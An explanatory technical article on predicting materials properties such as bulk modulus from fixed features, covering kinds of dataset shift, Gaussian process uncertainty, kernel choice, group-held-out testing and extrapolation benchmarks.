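# Fixed-Feature Predictors and Gaussian Process Uncertainty Under Dataset Shift

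## Fixed features, dataset shift and Gaussian processes

A fixed-feature predictor uses a fixed rule to turn each input into a list of numbers, and a simple model that learns from data to map those numbers to an answer. Materials scientists fit such predictors to chemical descriptors, and researchers who evaluate AI models fit them to text embeddings or to a network's internal activations. These predictors take little compute and are often accurate on data that resemble the training data. A dataset shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the new data, and a predictor can lose most of its accuracy under one without any outward sign. A Gaussian process is a type of simple model that may help here, because it gives a variance with each prediction and can compute it without the correct answers for the new data.

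### A stiffness predictor and two databases

Bulk modulus, measured in gigapascals (GPa), is how strongly a material resists uniform compression. Calculating it for one crystal takes a lot of computer time, even with density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for the quantum mechanics of electrons. The Materials Project, a public database of DFT results, covers about 155,000 crystals but has usable bulk moduli for fewer than 13,000 of them, and a predictor could estimate the missing values.

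One way to build fixed features with little computation is to start from the chemical formula alone. Magpie, a set of descriptors that Ward and colleagues introduced in 2016, takes 22 properties of the elements, such as melting point and electronegativity, and computes the same statistics for each property over the elements in the formula, so every formula gives a list of the same length. *Statistical Embeddings for Similarity, Retrieval, and Interpretable Alignment of Numeric Tabular Datasets* (2026) lists these statistics as the mean, range, minimum, maximum and mean absolute deviation. In magnesium oxide, for example, magnesium has an electronegativity of 1.31 and oxygen 3.44, so the mean is about 2.38 and the range 2.13.

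Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, used XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, to predict bulk modulus from the Magpie descriptors of 12,853 crystals, keeping a fifth for testing. It reached an R² of 0.882. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.) They then replaced the descriptors with the internal activations of two frozen neural networks, ORB-v3 and UMA-S, trained to predict the energies of atomic structures and the forces on the atoms. R² rose to 0.951 and 0.958. The typical error was about 17 GPa, compared with a spread of 77 GPa in the data.

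Stepurko and Laulainen then tested the predictors built on network activations, but not their other predictors, on JARVIS-DFT, a database whose maintainers used a different version of DFT. On JARVIS crystals with no counterpart in the Materials Project, the bulk modulus predictor scored only 0.03 below a predictor trained on JARVIS itself. Another predictor estimated energy above hull, which is how far a crystal's energy lies above that of the most stable combination of competing phases. It used features from the same two frozen networks, but its R² fell from around 0.95 on the original database to −1.1 on JARVIS.

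*Predicting Elastic Properties of Materials from Electronic Charge Density* (2020) provides a smaller piece of evidence on chemical descriptors. Its neural network combined Magpie descriptors with electron density data, and was trained on the Materials Project and tested on a different database, OQMD. For 329 crystals, the predicted bulk moduli agreed well with the DFT values, but the predictions of shear modulus (resistance to a change of shape) were much further off. All 329 crystals had the same cubic symmetry, so this was a fairly easy test.

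### Fixed features and the two-step predictor

Fixed features are descriptions of each input, computed by a rule or a frozen model, that do not change while the predictor is fitted. If φ is the feature map and g is the simple model, the prediction for an input x is g(φ(x)), and fitting changes only g. Magpie features are fixed because their rule comes from a table of the elements. The activations of ORB-v3 are also fixed if the network's weights stay frozen while g is fitted. Training a whole network on stiffness data would not keep the features fixed, because each training step would change both φ and g.

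g cannot recover information that φ leaves out. Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, so Magpie gives them identical features, although diamond is far stiffer. Magpie also cannot distinguish between other polymorphs, which are crystals with the same formula but different arrangements of atoms. Activations from a network that takes the atomic structure as input can differ between polymorphs, which probably explains part of their advantage over Magpie.

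A good feature map also places inputs with similar answers near each other. Stepurko and Laulainen checked this by predicting each property from a crystal's nearest neighbors in feature space, with no fitting. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the score was within 0.06 of XGBoost's. This matters because the usual Gaussian process depends entirely on distances in feature space.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

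Let p(x, y) be the probability of meeting an input x together with an answer y in the training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, worked with a broad notion of shift, under which the test data come from any distribution q(x, y) that differs from p(x, y). It helps to ask which factor of p(x, y) has changed. There are two ways to factor it:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

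In a **covariate shift**, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. For example, a model trained on oxides may be used to screen nitrides. The inputs are new, but the same physics links a crystal's structure to its stiffness. This kind of shift may do no harm. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a classifier with one input and a single boundary between two classes, applied to inputs spread over the whole range. The new inputs are unfamiliar whether the training data cluster around the boundary or lie only at the extremes. The classifier does well in the first case but badly in the second, because data at the extremes don't determine where the boundary is.

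In a **label shift**, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. Suppose 2% of the training crystals are very stiff, and some chemical pattern occurs in 80% of those and 10% of the others. By Bayes's rule, a crystal with the pattern has a 14% chance of being very stiff. In a new collection where 30% are very stiff, that chance rises to 77%. A label shift therefore changes p(y | x), but anyone who knows the new base rate can correct for it.

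In a **concept shift**, p(y | x) itself changes, so the same input has a different answer. The hull energies above are an example. Among the crystals that appear in both databases, the median energy above hull is 0.015 electronvolts per atom in the Materials Project and 1.78 in JARVIS. To measure the effect, Stepurko and Laulainen took shared crystals that the predictor had not trained on and swapped the structures and the labels separately. The labels accounted for 2.32 of the total drop of 2.53 in R². Better features would not have prevented that part of the drop, because the predictor had learned one database's labels and was tested against the other's.

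Fixed features complicate this scheme a little, because the simple model receives φ(x) rather than x. If most pure carbon crystals are graphite in the training data but diamond in the new data, the change is a covariate shift in terms of full crystal structures. It becomes a concept shift in terms of Magpie descriptors, because the description "pure carbon" now goes with a much higher stiffness. An incomplete feature map can therefore turn a fairly harmless covariate shift into a harmful concept shift.

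Real dataset shifts also tend to combine more than one kind of change. Alvi and Arróyave (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science*, fitted models of bulk modulus to 500 known crystals with DFT labels, then tested them on crystals produced by a generative model and labeled with a machine-learned potential, so both the inputs and the source of the labels changed.

The evidence for pooling the databases is poor. In *Not as simple as we thought*, Ottomano, De Felice and colleagues (2023) added outside data to training sets for a range of properties. For bulk modulus, they added 6,221 values from the Materials Project to 4,822 from the AFLOW database. Simple models such as ridge regression and random forests consistently got worse on the original test data. The paired databases mostly had similarly shaped distributions of values, so the decline would have been hard to predict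 from histograms.

Data are in-distribution if they come from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. Researchers have no agreed test for whether a single input is OOD. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, point out that no universal mathematical definition exists, and count an input as OOD if it is improbable or impossible under p(x). Other researchers hold out a category, such as all carbides, and call that OOD.

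### From the bell curve to a Gaussian process

A bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, describes one uncertain number by its mean and variance. For two uncertain numbers, it also needs their covariance, which measures how strongly they vary together. Suppose the stiffnesses of two crystals are unknown, each with mean 0 and variance 1 after rescaling the units, and their covariance is 0.88. If a calculation gives a value of 2 for the first crystal, the best guess for the second rises from 0 to 1.76, and its variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.88², or about 0.23. A Gaussian process makes the same kind of update for many numbers at once.

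Formally, a Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Before any data arrive, this distribution is the prior. It has a mean function, which people often set to zero after rescaling the answers, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. (From here on, x stands for the feature list of an input.) A common choice is the squared exponential or RBF kernel:

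k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The kernel is 1 when the two inputs coincide and drops toward 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be for data at one to still affect the prediction at the other. Each feature can also have its own length scale, as in *Uncertainty Prediction for Machine Learning Models of Material Properties* (2021), which used a GP to predict bulk modulus and other properties. The full set of 1,557 chemical and structural descriptors was too large for a GP to handle well, so the study kept only those that ranked among the 50 most important in all three of its best models.

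Now the data come in. Let X be the training inputs and y their answers, and assume that each answer equals the true function value plus Gaussian noise of variance s². K is the table of kernel values between every pair of training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. Conditioning the prior on these data gives the posterior, which at a new input x∗ is again a bell curve. D'Angelo and Henning give the standard formulas for its mean and variance:

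posterior mean = k(x∗, X) [K + s²I]⁻¹ y

posterior variance = k(x∗, x∗) − k(x∗, X) [K + s²I]⁻¹ k(X, x∗)

In the formula for the mean, k(x∗, X) lists the similarity between the new input and each training input. The product [K + s²I]⁻¹y turns the training outputs into weights. The inverse keeps near-duplicates from counting as independent evidence and shrinks the weights when the noise is large. The prediction is the sum of these similarities, each multiplied by its training point's weight. Far from all the data, every similarity is close to zero, so the prediction falls back to the prior mean.

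This fallback makes the prior mean important when data are scarce. Alvi and Arróyave replaced a constant prior mean with a small network whose weights a language model wrote from general knowledge of materials. With five labels, the rank correlation between the GP's predictions and the true values on crystals rose from 0.15 to 0.95.

In the variance formula, k(x∗, x∗) is the prior variance, the uncertainty before any data. The second term is the amount by which the training data reduce it. This reduction is large when x∗ has high covariance with the training inputs, especially if those inputs don't largely duplicate one another, and it is zero when x∗ has no covariance with any of them.

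A single training point is enough to show both formulas at work. Let its answer be 2, with noise variance 0.1 and the RBF kernel:

| Distance from the training point, in length scales | Kernel value | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.60 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

A training point has almost no effect on a GP's prediction three length scales away. As inputs move away from the training data, the predictive variance rises toward the prior variance, which makes a GP attractive for detecting dataset shift. Whether this rise occurs depends on the kernel.

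### The answers do not enter the variance

The answers y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. If the answer in the example had been −2 or 200, the last column of the table would be the same. Once the user has chosen a kernel and a noise level, the variance depends only on where the inputs lie. In practice the answers do affect the variance indirectly, because users commonly choose ℓ and s² to make the training answers as probable as possible under the prior.

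The variance depends on a crystal's features and not on its label, so a user can compute it for ten thousand candidate crystals before running a single DFT calculation. This is also the method's main limitation. A crystal with practically the same structure in the Materials Project and in JARVIS gets practically the same features, and hence the same variance, even if its energy above hull differs between the two databases by more than an electronvolt per atom. The variance can respond to a covariate shift if the shift changes the features, but not to a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

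Even a correct GP cannot remove all error. Epistemic uncertainty, which a GP measures with its posterior variance, is the part that more data would reduce. Noise uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is the scatter in measurements that remains however much data is collected, and its variance is s². In the example above, taking ten measurements at the training point instead of one would reduce the posterior variance there from 0.09 to 0.01, but an eleventh measurement would still scatter around the true value with variance 0.1. An error bar for a new measurement should therefore include both variances, while an alarm for unfamiliar inputs should use only the posterior variance.

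Whether a GP can learn a difference between materials or has to treat it as noise depends on the features. DFT gives practically the same stiffness every time for the same crystal and settings. But Magpie descriptors are identical for diamond and graphite, so a GP that uses them has to treat the difference in stiffness as noise, and data on more carbon crystals would not shrink it. With features that describe the arrangement of the atoms, the GP can learn this difference. A GP with poor features can therefore have a small posterior variance and still make a very large error.

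### Three questions for the user

The first question when using a fixed-feature predictor on new data is whether **the features carry over**, meaning that a relation learned on the old data still gives good predictions on the new. A high score on test data from the original dataset is weak evidence that they do. In *A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction*, Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) trained models on 90 descriptors of crystals in the 2018 Materials Project to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, then tested them on alloys that the database had added by 2021. A random forest's R² fell from 0.977 on ordinary test data to −0.119 on the new alloys, while XGBoost's fell from 0.984 to 0.582 with identical descriptors. Whether features carry over therefore depends partly on the simple model trained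 on them.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of whether the variance rises where the predictions fail when the features do not carry over. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three shifted crystals have variances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three familiar ones have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The shifted crystal has the higher variance in eight of the nine shifted-familiar pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

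Results on real materials can be far lower. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors of unfamiliar inputs on the frozen features of networks trained to predict materials properties such as bulk modulus. It divided crystals into in-distribution and OOD by a chemical or structural rule, for instance nitrides against everything else. The best detector averaged an AUROC of 0.531. None of the 15 was a GP, but many rely on distances or densities in feature space, much as a GP with an RBF kernel does, so GPs may also do poorly. In 111 of the 264 settings, however, the networks predicted the OOD crystals no worse than the in-distribution ones, so failing to flag the OOD crystals there would not have harmed the user. *MOOD* also trained classifiers with access to the correct OOD labels. In some settings these classifiers succeeded where the detectors had failed. In others they failed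 too, which suggests that the features there contained little usable information about the shift.

The user also needs to know whether the variances are the right size. AUROC doesn't measure this because it depends only on their ranking, which stays the same if every variance is multiplied by 100. Instead, the user can count how often the true answer falls inside the stated error bars. *Electronic manifolds for extrapolative alloy discovery* (2026) reports such a count for a GP that predicted the bulk modulus of alloys. On held-out compositions from the same dataset, 65.1% of the answers fell within one standard deviation and 92.3% within two, close to the 68% and 95% expected from a Gaussian. This agreement, called calibration, may not hold under dataset shift. Ovadia and colleagues adjusted the confidence of neural-network image classifiers using familiar images. The classifiers were then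 well calibrated on more images of the same kind, but their calibration error grew as the images became more distorted.

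## Testing whether the features carry over to a new dataset

A user who has correct answers for a random sample of the new data can run the predictor on that sample and measure the error. Usually there are few such answers or none, because the predictor is meant to avoid the work of producing them. The user can then split the old data so that the test part differs from the training part in roughly the way the new data will differ from the old, and measure the error on the test part. A large error can have several causes, which call for different remedies.

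### Four causes of failure

| Cause | Sign | Does it show without new answers? |
|---|---|---|
| The features omit something the answer depends on | Inputs with nearly the same features have very different answers | Only if the old data already contain such pairs |
| The model relies on a feature whose link to the answer is peculiar to the training data | Removing the feature raises the error on the old data but lowers it on the new | Sometimes |
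| The new inputs lie where there were no training data | Few training inputs are nearby in feature space | Yes |
| The relation between inputs and answers has changed | Errors are large even where training inputs are close by | No |

Information missing from the features can go unnoticed for a long time. For example, Magpie gives graphite and diamond identical descriptors, but this causes no visible error until diamond appears in the data. A user who suspects an omission can search the labeled data for pairs with the same features but different labels, or try richer features.

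Missing coverage is easier to find. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024), Li, Rubungo and colleagues left out one chemical element at a time, trained models on the remaining crystals and tested them on crystals containing that element. They compressed the features to two dimensions and estimated how densely the training data surrounded each test crystal. For ALIGNN, a neural network that treats a crystal as a graph of linked atoms, 76% of the crystals containing magnesium in the JARVIS database lay in well-covered regions, and predictions were much worse for the other 24%. Only 13% of the crystals containing oxygen lay in well-covered regions, and R² was above 0.9 for those and close to zero for the rest.

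The average error tended to fall as density rose, but density only roughly predicted the error on a single crystal. Two dimensions also leave out much of the feature space, so crystals that look close together may be far apart when all the features are included. When a neural network learns the features, the shift may disappear inside the network, as Yu and colleagues found in some settings of MOOD.

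A changed relation is hard to distinguish from poor coverage unless the same inputs appear in both datasets, as they did for the energies above hull. Li and colleagues faced this problem with hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, whose compounds had the worst predictions. They trained a second XGBoost model to predict the errors of the first, and measured which features its corrections depended on. The corrections depended far more on composition than on structure, and they concluded that the link between chemistry and formation energy is drastically different for these elements. But most of the oxygen crystals in JARVIS also lay outside the training data, and the same physics applies to all of them. The errors may instead arise because the relation learned from other elements extends badly to a region with no training data.

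Labeling some of the new compounds would help under either explanation. ALIGNN's predictions for oxygen compounds were systematically too high, but their correlation with the true energies was 0.9. A straight-line correction, fitted to enough labeled oxygen compounds, would raise R² to the square of that correlation, or about 0.81. For hydrogen compounds the correlation was 0.7, so the same kind of correction would bring R² to only about 0.49.

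### A feature that reverses its meaning

A small example shows how much damage one unreliable feature can do. Let the answer u follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Feature 1 is u plus noise of variance 1, and feature 2 is u plus noise of variance 0.25, so feature 2 looks like the better measurement. The two noises are independent of each other and of u. Least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest average squared error, has to solve two equations:

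2w₁ + w₂ = 1

w₁ + 1.25w₂ = 1

The numbers on the left are the variances and covariance of the features, and those on the right are the features' covariances with u. The solution is w₁ = 1/6 and w₂ = 4/6, so the model relies mostly on feature 2.

In the new data, feature 2 is minus u plus the same noise. The prediction is now −u/2 plus some noise, where it used to be 5u/6 plus the same noise, and it points the wrong way on average. The squared errors are:

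| Predictor | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the mean | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Feature 1 alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Feature 2 alone | 0.20 | 3.40 |
| Both features | 0.17 | 2.39 |

On the new data, the predictor that did best on the training data has more than twice the error of a constant guess. Feature 1 alone, which had three times the best predictor's error on the training data, still has an error of 0.50 on the new data.

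If the reversal affects more than 15% of the new inputs, feature 1 alone predicts better than the two features together, and above 37.5% so does the constant guess. If feature 2 instead becomes pure noise with the same variance as before, the two-feature predictor has an error of 1.28, which is still worse than the constant guess.

Histograms of the individual features would not reveal the change, because each feature has the same mean, variance and bell-shaped distribution in both datasets. The correlation between the features changes from +0.63 to −0.63, so a check that looks at both together could detect it. If the predictor used only feature 2, no check on the inputs could detect the reversal. The features still contain the information, so with enough new answers the user could refit the weights to 1/6 and −4/6 and bring the error back to 0.17.

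On real data, one warning sign is that further training reduces error on familiar inputs but increases it on others. Li and colleagues trained XGBoost on JARVIS crystals without fluorine. As they added trees, the error on similar crystals kept falling, but the error on fluorine compounds fell for only about 20 rounds and then rose. They also found that increasing the number of hydrogen-free OQMD training crystals from ten thousand to a million raised ALIGNN's error on hydrogen compounds fivefold. We would expect both results if the models were learning relations that hold only within the training data, but the results don't identify the features responsible.

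### Why a random split overstates accuracy

The usual test is to hold out a random fifth of the data and train on the rest. In the example above, this test would give an error of 0.17, because feature 2 has the same meaning in both parts of the old data. A random split can't reveal a difference between the old data and the new.

Another problem is that materials databases contain many near-copies, because researchers often find new materials by modifying known ones. If a test crystal has three near-copies in the database, the chance that at least one of them falls in the training part is 1 − 0.2³, or over 99%. A predictor that just looks up the most similar crystal would then score well. This probably contributed to the gap between ordinary test data and the alloys that the Materials Project added after 2018.

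For a long time, researchers compared predictors on random splits. *Benchmarking Materials Property Prediction Methods* (2020) introduced Matbench, a set of 13 prediction tasks with a common testing procedure, and its leaderboards became a standard reference. In *Structure-based out-of-distribution (OOD) materials property prediction*, Omee, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested eight graph neural networks on three of these tasks, replacing the random splits with splits that put unusual crystals in the test set.

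For refractive index, the best Matbench error with random splits was 0.27. One of the leading networks, coGN, had an error of 1.33 when the test set was a whole cluster of similar crystals, which is the fivefold increase that Yu and colleagues cite. The increase was larger for the formation energies of perovskites, a family of crystals with a common structure, where coGN's error rose from 0.027 to 0.81 electronvolts per unit cell, a factor of 30. But for shear modulus, CGCNN, an older and simpler network, had an error of 0.059 on a logarithmic scale on the held-out clusters, slightly better than the best random-split result of 0.067. A few very hard clusters produced much of the average error for refractive index, so it helps to check the error of each cluster as well as the average.

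### Holding out whole groups

The better rehearsal is to remove an entire group from the training data, test on it, and repeat the procedure for other groups. The main choice is how to define a group, and there are several common ways:

- **Clusters.** Omee and colleagues described each crystal by 1,024 fixed features based on its atoms' orbitals and neighbors, and divided the crystals into 50 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around shared centers. Each cluster served once as the test set.
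- **Isolated inputs.** They also picked 50 crystals from the sparsest regions of feature space and tested on these alone, or on each together with its nearest neighbors. Removing the neighbors as well prevents the model from learning the answer from a near-copy.
- **Chemical families.** The user leaves out every crystal that contains a given element, or any element from one row or column of the periodic table.
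- **Extreme answers.** The user leaves out the highest values, or the rarest ones. This suits a search for record-breaking materials.

A group of materials that seems new to a chemist may still be easy for a model to predict. Li and colleagues ran more than 700 tests, each leaving out an element, a period, a column or a class of crystal symmetry, and the models did well on most of them. On formation energies in the Materials Project, ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements, and XGBoost with fixed descriptors did so for 68%. Left-out symmetry classes were even easier to predict. A slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into a non-cubic one with almost the same structure, so the training data still contain crystals very similar to those left out.

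The result for elements depends on how the features describe them. Some feature sets give each element its own column, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. If no training crystal contains fluorine, the fluorine column contains only zeros and the data can't determine its weight. Descriptors such as electronegativity place fluorine on the same scales as the elements in the training data. Similarly, features that rate what a test item demands can place a new item among old ones. With such descriptors, even a small dataset can be enough to make predictions for a new element. Li and colleagues trained XGBoost on about 1,200 structures made only from the six elements from chromium to copper. Leaving out one of the six gave an R² between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 for a random split.

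Chemists often test a model by holding out all the molecules that share a scaffold, which is a core of rings and the links between them. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025) compared seven ways of splitting eight datasets, using twelve models. Scaffold splits were hardly more difficult than random ones. The hardest splits held out clusters of molecules with similar fingerprints, which are fixed lists of the small groups of atoms in each molecule. The choice of split also affected which model looked best. The correlation between performance on familiar and unfamiliar molecules was about 0.9 with scaffold splits but only about 0.4 with cluster splits, so a user could choose a model by its score on familiar molecules in the first case but not reliably in the second.

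A user should therefore check that the held-out group is about as far from the training data, in feature space, as the new data are. If the new crystals are much farther away, the test is too easy. A split much harder than the real task may lead the user to reject a predictor that would have worked. A published ranking can't replace the user's own test. In Tan (2025), *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, which covers 1,375 tests on unfamiliar materials, none of the 12 graph neural networks was best throughout.

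### A constant guess and a simpler feature set

An error of 20 GPa is best judged against the error from always guessing the average training answer. A predictor that can't beat this guess on a held-out group isn't useful there, as in the sign-flip example. Materials Project's *matbench v0.1 matbench expt gap*, a leaderboard for predicting band gaps, includes a baseline of this kind called Dummy. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. Dummy has an average error of 1.14 electronvolts, and the best entry has an error of 0.29. A random forest with Magpie descriptors has an error of 0.45, so it achieves about four fifths of the best entry's improvement over Dummy.

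The tables in Omee and colleagues lack such a baseline, which would have been useful. Three of their networks, MEGNet, SchNet and DimeNet++, had errors of around 1.2 to 1.6 on the base-10 logarithm of shear modulus. An error of 1.4 on that scale means the prediction is off by a factor of 25, and a constant guess would almost certainly do better. The three networks also had nearly identical errors on most of the perovskite tests, despite their quite different designs. This looks more like a fault in training than an effect of unfamiliar crystals, and it makes the worst failures in the study hard to interpret.

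Another test is to fit the same simple model to a smaller set of features, preferably ones with a physical reason to affect the answer. If the full set predicts better on a random split but worse on the held-out groups, some of the extra features are probably unreliable. Fitting the model to each group separately can then show which weights change sign. A changed sign is a reason to drop the feature and test again, but it doesn't prove that the feature is at fault, because correlated features can make weights unstable even when the predictions are fine.

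If the richer features predict better on both kinds of split, the smaller set omits something useful. If both sets predict poorly on one group, the user can check how many training inputs lie near it. Large errors despite many nearby inputs suggest that either the relation between inputs and answers has changed or both feature sets omit relevant information. The user needs new answers or new features to tell which.

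### Predicting values beyond the training range

People who screen materials usually want exceptional ones, such as crystals stiffer than any in the training data. In *Known Unknowns*, Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) simulated this search on 12 tasks whose only input is the chemical formula. They held out the 5% of materials with the highest values, took a random 5% of the rest as an ordinary test set, and trained on what remained.

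Two of their methods fit a model to fixed descriptors of the elements in the formula. Ridge regression is a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and MODNet is a neural network that works on a selected subset of descriptors. CrabNet, another neural network, starts from descriptions of the elements that a language-processing method learned from scientific papers. Bilinear transduction, the method that Segal and colleagues propose, starts from a known material and predicts how the answer changes with the difference in features. The average errors for bulk modulus, in GPa, were:

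| Method | AFLOW, ordinary test | AFLOW, top 5% | Materials Project, ordinary test | Materials Project, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 15.4 | 74.0 | 36.9 | 151 |
| MODNet | 15.1 | 93.1 | 18.6 | 60.1 |
| CrabNet | 8.0 | 59.3 | 10.2 | 57.8 |
| Bilinear transduction | 13.1 | 47.4 | 19.4 | 45.8 |

On AFLOW, ridge regression and MODNet performed almost equally on ordinary crystals, and ridge regression was clearly better on the stiffest ones. On the Materials Project, ridge regression did much worse than MODNet. Across all 12 tasks, ridge regression had the lower error on extreme values for the six AFLOW properties, and MODNet had the lower error for the six properties from the other two collections. In those last six tasks, ridge regression already had about twice MODNet's error or more on the ordinary test, so a user would have had good reason to reject it before any extrapolation.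 Ridge regression may have done better on AFLOW because its descriptors and scaling followed a procedure from an earlier study of that dataset.

Since MODNet also uses fixed descriptors, the comparison doesn't show whether fixed features extrapolate better or worse than learned ones. The last row of the table is more informative. On these two databases, bilinear transduction used the same descriptors as ridge regression, yet its error on the stiffest Materials Project crystals was less than a third as large. Most of ridge regression's failure there must come from the linear model, not the features. A minority of very inaccurate predictions may also have inflated ridge regression's average error, since the standard error of 14 GPa over roughly 315 crystals implies that the individual errors had a standard deviation of about 250 GPa.

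The average error also doesn't show how often each model predicts values above the training range. On each database, MODNet did so for less than 1% of the stiffest crystals, while ridge regression did so for 12% on AFLOW and 7% on the Materials Project. But a screener may care more about the order of the candidates than about their exact values. Segal and colleagues mixed extreme and ordinary crystals, selected the 30% with the highest predictions, and measured what share of them belonged to the true top 30%. They gave extra weight to ordinary crystals selected by mistake, because ordinary crystals are far more common in practice. On AFLOW, MODNet scored 0.30 and ridge regression 0.22, although ridge regression had the lower average error. On the Materials Project they were almost tied, at 0.21 and 0.22. Bilinear transduction scored 0.40 and 0.60 on the two databases, respectively. The measure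 used in such a test should match the decision, because different measures can favor different predictors.

Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on molecules in *BOOM*, with 15 models and 10 properties from quantum-mechanical calculations. They estimated how common each property value is and held out the molecules with the rarest values, which mostly lie at the two ends of the range. No model did well on all ten properties. Even the best model's average error was three times as large on the held-out molecules as on ordinary ones. The models included a random forest and a small neural network that used 211 fixed descriptors from RDKit, a chemistry software package. A random forest averages property values from its training data, so it cannot predict a value outside their range.

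The weaker models, including neural networks, showed a similar pattern. They separated molecules near the top from those near the bottom, but their predictions leveled off near the edge of the training range, so a plot of predicted against true values was S-shaped. Ordinary R² can be high despite this. Suppose the true values are −10, −9, 9 and 10, and a model predicts −5 for the first two and 5 for the others. R² over all four is 0.77, although the model doesn't distinguish the two low values or the two high ones. Calculated separately at each end, R² is −81. Antoniuk and colleagues therefore averaged the R² values from the two ends.

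All the models did poorly on four properties that depend closely on a molecule's electrons, such as the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is distributed. Antoniuk and colleagues suggest that the inputs lack an explicit description of the electrons. The evidence that information was missing is mixed, because several models received the type and position of every atom. These in principle determine how the electrons are arranged, so the information was probably present but hard for those models to extract. Two of them normally use a special output stage for dipole moments, which Antoniuk and colleagues left out, so the results may understate how well these two can predict that property.

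Both studies used the same held-out data to choose settings and to report error, so the reported errors are not fair estimates for new data. Segal and colleagues tried several settings of bilinear transduction on AFLOW and reported the lowest error on the extreme values, although they found that the settings made little difference. Antoniuk and colleagues tuned Chemprop, a graph neural network for molecules, on the held-out molecules, and its error fell by 60% for density and 23% for heat of formation. A user who wants to tune a predictor for unfamiliar inputs needs one held-out group for tuning and another for the final test.

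Adding labeled data from the new region was more reliable than tuning. Antoniuk and colleagues moved some of the extreme molecules into Chemprop's training data and tested it on the rest. The error fell for seven of eight properties, and the improvement was sizable even when the added molecules were only about 4% of the data. The exception was the dipole moment, which depends on a molecule's three-dimensional shape, while Chemprop receives only the molecule's atoms and bonds.

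## Choosing a kernel whose variance grows away from the data

A GP's variance far from the training data can be high or close to zero, depending on the kernel. Bayes's rule works the same way in both cases, so a user who wants to use the variance to detect unfamiliar inputs must choose a kernel that makes the variance rise away from the data.

### One training point and three kernels

Suppose the inputs have a single feature and the only training point is at 0, with noise variance 0.01. For a kernel that equals 1 at distance zero, the posterior variance at distance d is

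1 − k(d)² / 1.01

With the RBF kernel and a length scale of 1, k(d)² is exp(−d²), so the variance one unit away is 1 − 0.368/1.01, or 0.64. The table compares this kernel with two others. The Matérn-3/2 kernel, (1 + √3d) exp(−√3d), describes rougher functions, which have a slope everywhere but can bend sharply. The periodic kernel, exp(−2 sin²(πd/6)), describes functions that repeat every 6 units.

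| Distance from the training point | RBF | Matérn-3/2 | Periodic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The RBF variance rises quickly as an input leaves the data, but it soon levels off and no longer indicates how far away the input is. It is 0.9999 at a distance of 3, and at 30 it differs from 1 by less than a computer can normally store. The Matérn variance levels off too, because the variance approaches the prior variance under any kernel that falls to zero with distance. To find which of two remote crystals is farther from the data, a user can compute each crystal's distance to its nearest training input.

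A longer length scale delays the leveling off of the variance, but it also makes small departures from the data harder to detect. With a length scale of 10, the RBF variance is about 0.1 at a distance of 3, well below its value at 30, and only 0.02 at a distance of 1.

The periodic kernel gives the same variance at 6 and 30 as at the training point. This is correct if the function repeats, because a measurement at 0 is then as good as one at 30. Otherwise the variance is too low, and there is no way to detect this from the training data.

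A linear kernel behaves differently again. It multiplies two inputs feature by feature and adds up the products, which amounts to assuming that the answer is a weighted sum of the features. The GP's mean is then the prediction of ridge regression. With two features, a training point at (1, 0) and the same noise, the posterior variance at (a, b) is

0.0099a² + b²

The variance is 0.01 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1). The training point gives information about only the first feature's weight, so the variance increases mainly in directions the data don't cover. Along the first feature's axis, it doesn't reach 1 until (10, 0). With a hundred training points at (1, 0), the variance at (30, 0) would be only 0.09. The variance is zero at (0, 0), even though there are no data there, because every weighted sum of the features is zero at that point.

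### Why Bayesian inference is not enough

D'Angelo and Henning make the general point with a thought experiment in which only two functions, g and h, could have produced the answers, and the two differ at every input. Once a few measurements in one small region have shown that g is correct, no uncertainty about the function remains, even at inputs that look nothing like the training data.

Suppose h lies one unit above g everywhere, the noise variance is 0.25, and the two functions are equally likely at first. Five typical measurements of g then raise the odds in its favor to about 22,000 to 1. The variance due to uncertainty about which function is right falls from 0.25 to 0.00005 at every input. The inference is correct, but the prior contained no functions that agree at the measured inputs and differ elsewhere. An RBF kernel has a prior with many such functions, so its variance can stay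 high far from the data.

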